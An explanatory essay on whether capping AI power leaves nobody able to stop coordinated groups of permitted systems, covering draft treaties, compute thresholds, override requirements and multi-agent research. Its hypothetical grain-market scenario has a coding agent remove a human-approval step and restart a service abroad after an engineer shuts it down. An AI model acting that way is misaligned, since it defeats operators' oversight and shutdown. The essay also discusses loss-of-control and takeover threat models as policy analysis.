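# Does capping the power of AI leave no one able to stop rogue narrow systems?

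## What is the trade-off between capping AI and being able to stop it?

An AI cap is a legal limit on how powerful any single AI system can be. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements that would impose one. The strictest version is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that no state gains if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control. Supporters of caps do not usually want to give up AI altogether. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in August, wants governments to pause advanced AI and steer developers towards "controllable AI tools".

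Caps on AI are usually set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a compute threshold as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must monitor every collection of chips that exceeds it. Compute is only a proxy for power. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favors limiting models by what they can do, but it still sets its limits in FLOP. Monitoring under the draft starts at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen high-end AI chips can perform in about a week.

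Critics object that if a cap bans everyone from running a stronger system, nobody will have one available to stop several weaker systems that go wrong together.

### A scenario

Suppose a cap is in force and everyone obeys it. A fund uses an AI to trade grain contracts. A freight company in another country uses one to decide what to load, where to store it and which trucks go where. A software contractor maintains both firms' ordering software with a coding agent, an AI that uses software tools to work through many steps with little human direction. Regulators have tested all three systems and found nothing wrong.

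Then a drought raises the price of grain. The freight system treats a rising price as a forecast of shortage, so it fills its warehouses early. Deliveries to mills fall, and the price rises again. The trading system has learned that prices rise after freight delays, so it buys more. Meanwhile, both firms' systems keep asking the coding agent for faster data and fewer holds. The agent removes a step that made large orders wait for a person's approval, because all its tests still pass without that step. The cycle now repeats in minutes instead of days, and mills begin to close. An engineer switches off the ordering service, but the coding agent has a standing task to keep that service running, so the agent restarts it on rented servers abroad.

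Nobody planned any of this, and the trading and freight systems never exchanged messages, but they did coordinate, in the sense that they adjusted their actions to one another. Systems can coordinate through messages or shared signals such as prices, and copies of a single model may act in step without any signal.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, and they expect such groups to move into energy management and transport networks. They list feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another as a distinct danger, but they also call such groups of agents rare. This had changed little by mid-2026, when Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups about what they were running for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.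 Few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another. The scenario requires only a shared market and a shared piece of software, so it could occur without such connections.

### The argument in four premises

The objection to caps comes to this:

1. A cap binds the would-be rescuer as well as everyone else.
2. Systems under the cap can together do more than any one of them.
3. Stopping such a group takes more capability than the group has.
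4. Nothing else, whether law, access to hardware or cooperation, makes up the difference.

If all four hold for the same group of permitted systems at the same time, then a cap leaves open the possibility that no one can stop that group. The argument fails if any one of them is false. It would not be enough to show that agents combine well on mathematics problems and, separately, that hackers are hard to beat with weaker tools.

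This concern is narrower than the one critics usually raise. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Mindplex, argues that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one, so a ban leaves them exposed to anyone who breaks it. That argument depends on someone breaking the ban, whereas in the scenario above everyone complies, so even perfect enforcement would not help.

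Premise 1 looks true by definition, but it depends on the drafting. A treaty could license one body to exceed the limit. It also matters what the limit applies to. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate restrictions on training a model from restrictions on inference, which means running the model once it exists. A cap on training alone limits how strong each system is and says nothing about how many copies anyone may run. A government could then set ten thousand copies of a permitted model against a rogue group of one thousand. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta and a prominent opponent of restrictions, relies on something close to this. In 2024, as TIME reported, he argued that institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less, provided that everybody had similar models. That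 advantage survives a cap on training. It would shrink under a regime that rationed inference as well. (A critic told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", which is a separate problem.)

The same arithmetic helps the rogue systems, and this is much of the case for premise 2. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and hold more resources, and would then have the upper hand if they coordinated. Agents can also achieve more together by dividing up the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial analysis that no single agent can produce. An orchestrator assigns one agent to search for filings, another to extract the figures and another to run the calculations, then assembles the result. But agents that are put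 together do not always work as a team. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, and who find that training a group tends to settle into a state where each agent works alone.

Zuckerberg again states premise 3 most plainly. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he writes that society keeps bad actors in check by ensuring that defenders always have more power and resources. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, takes a similar view of cyber defence, where the advantage goes to whoever can obtain, afford and run the most capable systems. Both describe contests of skill against an opponent who fights back, and cutting the power to a building is not such a contest. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence may also speed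 up attackers, and that nobody can yet say with confidence which side will benefit more.

Premise 4 is the most sweeping of the four because it rules out every alternative. Present arrangements give it some support. Reid and colleagues find that when a failure spreads through infrastructure that many firms share, no single operator can halt it, and no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. But they add that the pieces of such an arrangement, like the trading halts of financial markets, are well understood. This is evidence that nobody has built the alternative yet, but the premise is true only if nobody could build it.

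### What it takes to override a system

Overriding an AI system means stopping or reversing what it is doing despite its resistance. This requires detection, authority, access and sufficient capability. The grain scenario shows that any one of these can be missing while the other three are in place, so it is a mistake to treat them as one, as people who debate caps often do.

A regulator with every legal power, access to every server and the best engineers in the country may still do nothing if its inspectors examine one system at a time and each system is within its limits. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated finance, contains a formal counterexample in which every agent passes its own checks while the group breaks the rule. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Tomašev and colleagues raise a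 related concern about what they call patchwork AGI, general ability that arises from a network of specialised agents and is found in no single one of them. People might not notice it because it might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching the network for tasks that it completes routinely and that none of its members could complete alone.

Now suppose that all three systems run on one company's cloud. Its engineers can see the loop in the traffic and could suspend all three accounts in a minute, but they lack the authority to do so. No customer has broken its contract, and if the freight system stops with medicines on the road, the cloud company may have to pay for them. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for such a halt. Public law does not obviously fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's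 AI Act attaches its duties to particular models and systems, partly by compute thresholds, while responsibility for what agents do is divided among many parties.

Even if a court orders a shutdown on the first morning, the order may name the wrong machines, because the coding agent may already have restarted the service on computers whose owners nobody has identified. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting advanced AI, write that shutting down a rogue AI is technically fairly simple if it runs in a few datacentres. If copies have spread to personal computers, they say, it may not be feasible at all, and their last resorts include cutting off parts of the electrical grid. Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download their parameters and no one can recall them. The 2025 treaty text concedes that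 it could not prevent people from using the ones already released.

The last of the four requirements is capability, the only one that a cap directly takes away. Even when the regulator knows what is happening, has its court order and can log in to every machine, its engineers have to undo several thousand changes to the ordering software without stopping deliveries to hospitals, and the coding agent writes new changes faster than they can read the old ones. A stronger AI would plainly help here. It might also spot the loop sooner, or break into machines that the court order does not cover, although somebody would have to authorise the break-in.

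The capability the regulator needs also depends on how much damage it will accept. Switching everything off takes very little skill, but stopping the harmful part while keeping the rest running is hard.

### Narrow systems and capped general agents

A narrow system is competent in one domain or a few. The trading and freight systems in the scenario are narrow. The coding agent probably is not, because today's coding agents run on general-purpose language models and do one job only because someone assigned it to them. A system with general abilities that is under the legal limit is better described as a capped system. A compute limit does not separate narrow systems from capped ones, because it restricts the number of operations regardless of how broad a system's abilities are.

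Most of the evidence concerns general agents. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars also plan, act and observe in a loop, but they study only agents built on language models and do not claim that their findings apply to narrow systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were also general. Such findings apply only partly to narrow systems, because a general agent can write to other agents and can understand a shutdown notice well enough to work around it. A narrow trading system can do neither, which should make it easier to stop once someone has found it. But it coordinates through prices and leaves no messages for an investigator to read.

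In this field, a rogue system is one that acts outside its developer's and operator's intentions and control. The related term "loss of control" has several official definitions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only general-purpose systems, and only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Read literally, that excludes a runaway pair of narrow systems, even if they close many mills. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that fits narrow systems better. Under that definition, loss of control depends on whether the operator can still prevent or limit the unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The same paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

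*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence on AIs that seek power and excludes systems that are merely unpredictable. Nothing in the grain scenario seeks power, so it falls outside that review. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption will cause people to lose control even if no machine gains it.

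### One power or many

The dispute over caps builds on an older one about whether the world is safer with one dominant power or several. In a unipolar world, one actor or AI can overrule all others, while in a multipolar world several have comparable power. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein apply these terms to superintelligences and tentatively prefer many to one. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single one dominates, people face a ninety per cent chance of living under something hostile or indifferent. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain as junior members of a coalition. The preference weakens if the AIs fight persistently, since people could die in the crossfire.

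Their model of how a single winner emerges turns on time. The first AI to arrive prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the second AI's delay in getting started. A defender that prepares as fast as the attacker still loses, because it began later. The model deliberately leaves out two things people might do instead: decide never to build such systems, or set up effective means of detecting and disabling them. Those are the cap and the override. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the feasibility of the second an open question.

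Zuckerberg also favours having many superintelligent systems, and would get there by giving superintelligence to everyone. He most fears a single superintelligence that no other system can check. A cap also aims at a multipolar world, but by holding every system down to a similar level.

The extreme unipolar case is usually called a singleton. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligence, and he allows that a moral code might qualify if it spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton can also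 be internally diverse, as a liberal democracy is.

Bostrom likes that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers cannot, especially arms races. His main reservation is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If one state among many goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, but a singleton has no neighbours to do this.

A singleton may be a human institution, so a powerful authority can exist without a powerful AI. A treaty body that could inspect every datacentre and switch off any system in it would hold a good part of the power Bostrom describes, even if every AI were of middling strength and the body owned none of them. The case for caps depends on something like that body, or several bodies that together do its work, being able to act without a stronger AI of its own, which would be impossible if premises 3 and 4 are true.

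## What would a cap forbid, and what would still run under it?

Premise 1 is that a cap binds the would-be rescuer along with everyone else. Whether it does depends on how the cap is drafted. The most detailed text to test this on is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They modelled much of it on nuclear, chemical and naval arms control. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections.

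### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause them if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone may train any model below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training of an existing model, and applies to every model that predates the agreement.

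The ban starts at a level of training compute that developers had already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above their line by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that about 30 had passed 10^25 FLOP. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and because they wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great navies scrapped dozens of capital ships. Unlike that treaty, the draft lets everyone keep the models they already have.

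The coalition would enforce these limits through hardware. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips, would have 120 days to put it in a declared facility, though a large datacentre could become one itself. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.) Inspectors would then monitor the chips by using cameras, checking power readings and rerunning jobs that the owner had declared. They could also require off-switches that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to power them off.

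Much of what the draft proposes would also be useful to anyone trying to stop rogue systems. An international body would know where most of the world's AI chips are and might be able to turn them off. But these powers are meant for catching prohibited training, and a rogue group of permitted systems might not be training anything.

### What may still run

The draft agreement lets chips in the declared facilities keep running existing models, with no limit on the number of copies. The drafters say that controls on inference would be more invasive, and that inspectors can verify far more easily that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. The danger they had in mind was the creation of superintelligence, and in August 2025 they thought existing models were probably too weak to speed that up much just by running.

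One of their suggested inspection methods would even favour running copies. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables, leaving a datacentre able to run models but not train them. Its owner could then use every chip to run copies. The Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would eventually restrain total computation. The drafters intend that power to stop states from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, and they would still allow modest growth.

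The cap would allow a government to run ten thousand copies of a permitted model against a rogue group of one thousand. It would also have allowed the owner of the thousand copies to run them, at least until they went rogue.

The research restrictions leave a similar gap. The draft restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. It does not list arranging finished models into teams, and its definition of frontier methods excludes anything, such as prompting, that does not change a model's parameters. The commentary is looser and also mentions inference algorithms. It acknowledges that someone may discover a way of prompting that makes an old AI perform much better, and it assigns the technical body to watch for this. A company that found a better way to coordinate a thousand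 old models might therefore be within the rules, but the technical body would have to rule on it.

### Emergencies and exemptions

The technical body's Director-General could immediately tighten the training limits, the definition of a large cluster or the research rules if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The draft agreement also authorises "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on datacentres. A state may take them only to stop someone from developing or deploying superintelligence, normally after sanctions and other pressure have failed.

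None of this fits the grain scenario. Lowering the training limit for thirty days does not affect systems that finished training last year. Nobody in the scenario is developing superintelligence, so no state could invoke the clause on Protective Actions. The ordinary dispute procedure gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. That is quick for a treaty, but the loop repeats in minutes. The authority to halt running systems would have to come from somewhere else.

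The draft allows more exemptions than critics of caps tend to assume. The technical body may license particular activities, including training runs above 10^24 FLOP, if its Director-General considers them safe. The examples given are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Defensive AI is not among them, but the list is open-ended, so the text would allow the coalition to train a system stronger than anyone else may build and keep it for emergencies. Superintelligence would remain banned. Washington or Beijing could veto the licence, and it seems optimistic to expect both to agree that building an AI to break into other people's computers is safe.

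### A limit on running as well as training

The cap proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is a thousand times higher than the draft agreement's, but it also covers AI in operation. It would limit the computation used to produce any AI output to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of any system to 10^20 FLOP per second. Both figures could change later.

For each output, he counts every computation that could have changed it, including the running and training of the model and of any other model that supplied data or input. The count goes back through earlier computations and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. The total must stay under 10^27, and the speed limit applies to how fast it grows from one output to the next.

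Agents that pass work to one another would therefore count as one system. For copies of the same model, the computation used in training counts once, but the computation used to run each copy is added together. This is the only proposal here that limits a team as a whole. It also limits how long a team can run unsupervised. If each output feeds into the next and no person intervenes, a team running at the maximum speed would reach the 10^27 limit in 10^7 seconds, about 116 days.

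The speed limit is generous, though. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, so the limit of 10^20 allows about 100,000. If each agent had its own chip, 100,000 agents could legally work as one system.

The count is also hard to apply to systems that coordinate through a market. In the grain scenario, the freight system's decisions move the price, and the trading system responds to the price. Read literally, Aguirre's definition adds the freight system's computation to the trading system's total, along with that of every other algorithm that affects the price of grain. Regulators would end up treating much of the economy as one AI. They would presumably decide instead that people in the market had changed the trading system's input enough that the freight system's computation should not be included. The two systems would then be counted separately, and both would be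 allowed.

Aguirre's other rules would hardly restrict them either. He considers systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence the most dangerous, and reserves the strictest liability for those. Narrow systems can qualify for ordinary liability, and he counts an auction-bidding bot among the least problematic kinds of AI. He also recommends combining limited systems into larger ones, in which only the whole is both general and highly capable, as long as people can monitor and control it. The firms in the scenario don't meet that condition.

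Aguirre makes no exception for a rescuer. Anything above either limit stays illegal until states agree to lift the cap. In a footnote, however, he says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, a plan that sends all frontier development through a single international body. Under that plan, premise 1 would be false from the start.

### A ban without a number

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues instead that no one anywhere should build it. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for the group, defines superintelligence as systems powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humanity. It calls chips and today's AI systems "precursors", which states would regulate and monitor under international agreements. These agreements would take effect only once enough countries had joined.

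They give no figure for computation, but they suggest penalties for states that build datacentres above a certain size, automate too much of their economy, or put general-purpose AI into their military command loops. The second penalty is unusual among the proposals because it concerns how much a country depends on AI rather than how strong any one system is. A country whose freight, trading and software all ran without people might break such a rule even if every system in it were mediocre.

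Leahy and Alfour oppose giving up precursors unilaterally because of their military and economic value. They describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as already superhuman at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their ban would not by itself prevent a government from using a similar model against rogue agents.

| Proposal | Does it limit single models? | Does it limit total computation? | Does it limit copies? | May any body hold something stronger? |
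|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Yes: 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for retraining old ones | No fixed limit, but the Executive Council may restrict chip production | No | Yes, under licence, if the US and China both allow it; never superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Yes: 10^27 FLOP | Not worldwide; 10^20 FLOP per second for each connected system | Only where copies feed one another's work | No, until states agree to lift the cap |
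| Leahy and Alfour | Only superintelligence, with no figure | No figure; states would regulate and monitor chips | No figure | Not superintelligence; weaker systems may be unequal |

Premise 1 is true of Aguirre's plan, since one ceiling applies to everybody. It is only partly true of the draft agreement, where the obstacle to a stronger system is that two rival powers must agree to it. It is least true of ControlAI's ban, because a world that forbids only superintelligence could still contain large differences in power, and the strongest permitted AI would probably belong to a major state.

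### Why a fixed line drifts

Better training methods get more out of the same computation every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same ones. Their estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency is about sixfold a year. Over two years that makes

6 × 6 = 36,

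so the same training budget does what 36 times as much did before. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then be worth 3.6 × 10^25 by the old methods. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25.

To keep permitted models as weak as they were at the start, the coalition would have to lower its limit to about 2.8 × 10^22 operations after two years. After roughly two years and seven months, the limit would reach 10^22 operations, which sixteen chips can perform in a week. Inspectors would then be searching for banned training runs on equipment the size of a couple of servers.

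Other estimates are slower. The 2025 draft agreement assumes a threefold gain each year, or ninefold in two years. Aguirre cites a yearly gain of 2.5 times for image recognition, or about sixfold in two years, and says that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved at that rate. Even at that rate, the draft's limit would have to fall to 10^22 in about five years. Averages also hide jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

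A high cap still allows AI to become more powerful. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 was above the training compute of any AI system that existed when he wrote, in March 2025, and each gain in efficiency lets developers build more capable systems within it. Outsiders may not know which models exceed a given limit. The 2025 agreement gives confident estimates of training compute for only some of the models it charts, because public data is lacking. But it also attributes recent advances in AI first and foremost to more computation, which supports controls on chips even if a fixed limit on each training run becomes less effective over time.

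A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computation gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computation, concludes that regulators must either cope with such numbers or raise the threshold over time. That is sensible advice for a rule that triggers paperwork, but the threshold for a ban has to fall, because raising it with the industry would permit stronger systems every year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny and combining it with other measures, whereas a hard cap would use compute to decide which models are banned.

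The drafters restrict research mainly because of this drift. If nobody finds better training methods, 10^24 FLOP will keep producing equally capable models. But small experiments are hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models came from work on fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. He instead lists 28 ways to check on researchers, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations, and guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. AI systems that do research would complicate this because they are easy to copy and harder to detect than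 people, though inspectors could monitor them intensively with fewer legal objections.

Scher calls the guess speculative, but it implies that the cap would work better than the sixfold figure suggests. A moderately effective research ban would slow the drift without stopping it. The coalition would still have to lower its limit from time to time, with the consent of both leading powers, and models that developers had trained legally under the old limit would still exist.

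### The models nobody can recall

Many of the models above the draft agreement's threshold have open weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the drafters put at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3. If the agreement came into force tomorrow, anyone with a copy of either model could keep it and run it.

The draft would also let anyone train such a model further without permission, using up to 10^22 FLOP. That may well be enough to undo some of its developer's safety training. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model.

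As long as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is less capable than the best released models, the models developers released before the agreement took effect, rather than the treaty's number, set the ceiling on what people may run. Every month of negotiation raises that ceiling. Once the agreement takes effect, the research restrictions and the limit on retraining old models would hold it roughly in place, which may be the most useful thing the draft does.

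Rescuers would benefit from the same rule. The draft bans training above the limit, but it does not require anyone to delete a model. Scher expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to serve their existing models. A laboratory that had trained a stronger model before the deadline and never released it could keep it on its own servers, and a government could ask the laboratory for help. Wherever closed models are ahead of open ones, as they are now, the cap would preserve that lead, though it would shrink if better methods made new permitted models as good as the old closed ones, or if someone stole the weights. Rescuers could well have a stronger system to call on without a licence or a new training run, but it would belong to a private company, and nobody would have chosen it for the job.

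Hardware could restrain open models to some extent. Aguirre proposes chips that run only with regular permission from a remote authority, which would let the authority stop a model by withholding the next permission. But older chips without the feature would remain in use, and the draft agreement does not require clusters below its sixteen-chip threshold to be in declared facilities. Its drafters expect that clusters of fewer than a hundred chips could become quite difficult to find.

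### Can a law say what it bans?

Compute is a poor measure, but a treaty can't solve this by banning the dangerous outcome directly. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post by a corporate lawyer on the forum LessWrong, explains why. If the law bans whatever could lead to human extinction, a court can be sure that somebody broke it only when it is too late. Nuclear agreements use quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer wants equally precise limits on what an AI can do, such as copy itself without help or acquire resources at scale.

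She also dislikes compute caps. She argues that policymakers will choose them because compute is easy to measure, and that company lawyers will then find ways around them, much as multinationals legally avoid most of the tax they would otherwise owe. In her view, an AI ban that companies "80% avoided" would be useless.

The objection applies most strongly to ControlAI. "Outsmart, outdo and outcompete humanity" is a fair description of what the group fears, but an inspector at a datacentre could not test for it. The 2025 draft also defines superintelligence by ability, as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but it adds a presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore only has to count operations. The draft relies on operations because nobody can confidently predict what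 a model will be able to do before training it, so a test of abilities would come after the dangerous step. It also cites the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided arguments about which bombs were too big.

People who replied to the lawyer's post also argued for acting on a rough definition. One suggested starting with an overly broad ban and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since waiting for a better definition uses up the time in which a ban would help. Another pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which listed precise features but missed its purpose because many of those features had little to do with how dangerous a gun is. The lawyer accepted that a government can at least enforce a hard limit on chips, even if the limit is imperfect.

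That seems right for bans on building a single strong AI, but precise limits can miss a group of permitted ones. The draft's numerical limits apply to training runs, so a group of finished models breaks none of them. Its vaguer wording might cover the group. The draft defines AI as any "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, and a thousand agents working together could plausibly count as one. But the group would be illegal as a superintelligence only if it could destroy humanity, and three systems that close the flour mills are far from able to do that.

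## Can several limited systems do together what none can do alone?

Premise 2 is that systems under a cap can together do more than any one of them. The most ambitious version is the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in December 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most AI safety methods assume that a company will build AGI as a single system, which it can then test. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first appear in a network of limited systems.

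### How a patchwork would form

AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level about one problem and then fail at an easier one. The software that developers wrap around a model, such as its tools and the steps it follows, makes it better at some jobs and often worse at others. Cost adds to this specialisation, because the best general model is too expensive for most work and businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough. As a result, there are many agents that are good at different things.

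An agent that lacks a skill can pass the task to one that has it. For example, an orchestrator can assemble a financial analysis from the work of three other agents. To delegate like this, agents need a standard way to communicate, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, or Agent2Agent, which connects them to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge.

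The network also needs a way to match tasks to agents, such as an orchestrator or a market in which agents buy skills from one another. A better orchestrator could suddenly make the network much more capable without any change to its models, and a cap on training would not restrict that improvement. The network could also include people. If agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a weaker kind of patchwork AGI.

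The paper suggests several ways to detect when such a network has emerged. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the strongest groups of agents complete, and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents exchange messages and look for stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". A regulator would need data from many companies to do any of this.

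The idea is older than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues trace it to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. By their account, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many modular services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent. If that is right, a cap on single systems blocks the less likely route to superintelligence. But a supporter of caps could conclude from Drexler's argument that banning single superintelligent agents would sacrifice little, if limited services can provide most of what people want from superintelligence.

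The DeepMind paper is about a future network. Experiments are needed to determine whether groups of agents outperform their members.

### Do teams beat single agents?

Teams of limited systems can do this on some tasks but fail badly on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a central coordinator, some let agents talk directly to one another, some did both, and some only pooled the answers of agents working separately. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so any difference in performance should have come from how the agents were organised.

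On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, which fits the DeepMind example. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to one another scored 9.2 per cent higher. But on a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every type of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute such losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages, which use up part of the computing budget.

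Adding agents also tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. This is awkward for caps, because a cap that keeps each agent weak will leave more tasks below that level, where teams are worth having. The 45 per cent figure is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in scores.

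Comparing a group of agents with a single agent on the same computing budget is a fair test of teamwork, but a rogue group would not have to stay within that budget. A thousand agents with a thousand times the computing power can attempt far more than one agent can, even if they waste most of that power. OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

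Some of the evidence concerns tasks that a rogue group might attempt. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. It also cites Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who showed that an adversary can combine two safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model does reliably alone. This result closely matches premise 2, except that a person combined the models.

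### Careful agents, careless teams

A group can also do harm that its members would have avoided if they had worked alone. Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which is impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

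(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Whoever builds the program therefore has to choose between money and patients. Teams of one manager and eight coders built programs that missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. Better models don't always make worse teams. When the job was to build a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

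Each coder worked on its own module, and the teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data. When an agent noticed that the program was missing patients, it often left the problem alone because the fault lay outside its module. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it happened without the coders agreeing to let patients die. Across all the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

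Letting agents chat as a group or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and giving one coder authority to change anyone's code. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

These teams lost a safeguard but did not gain any power that a single agent lacked, so the result is weaker than what premise 2 requires. It would still be a problem for a regulator that approves systems one at a time, because testing the single agent would have given no warning of the team's behaviour.

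### Many users, many agents

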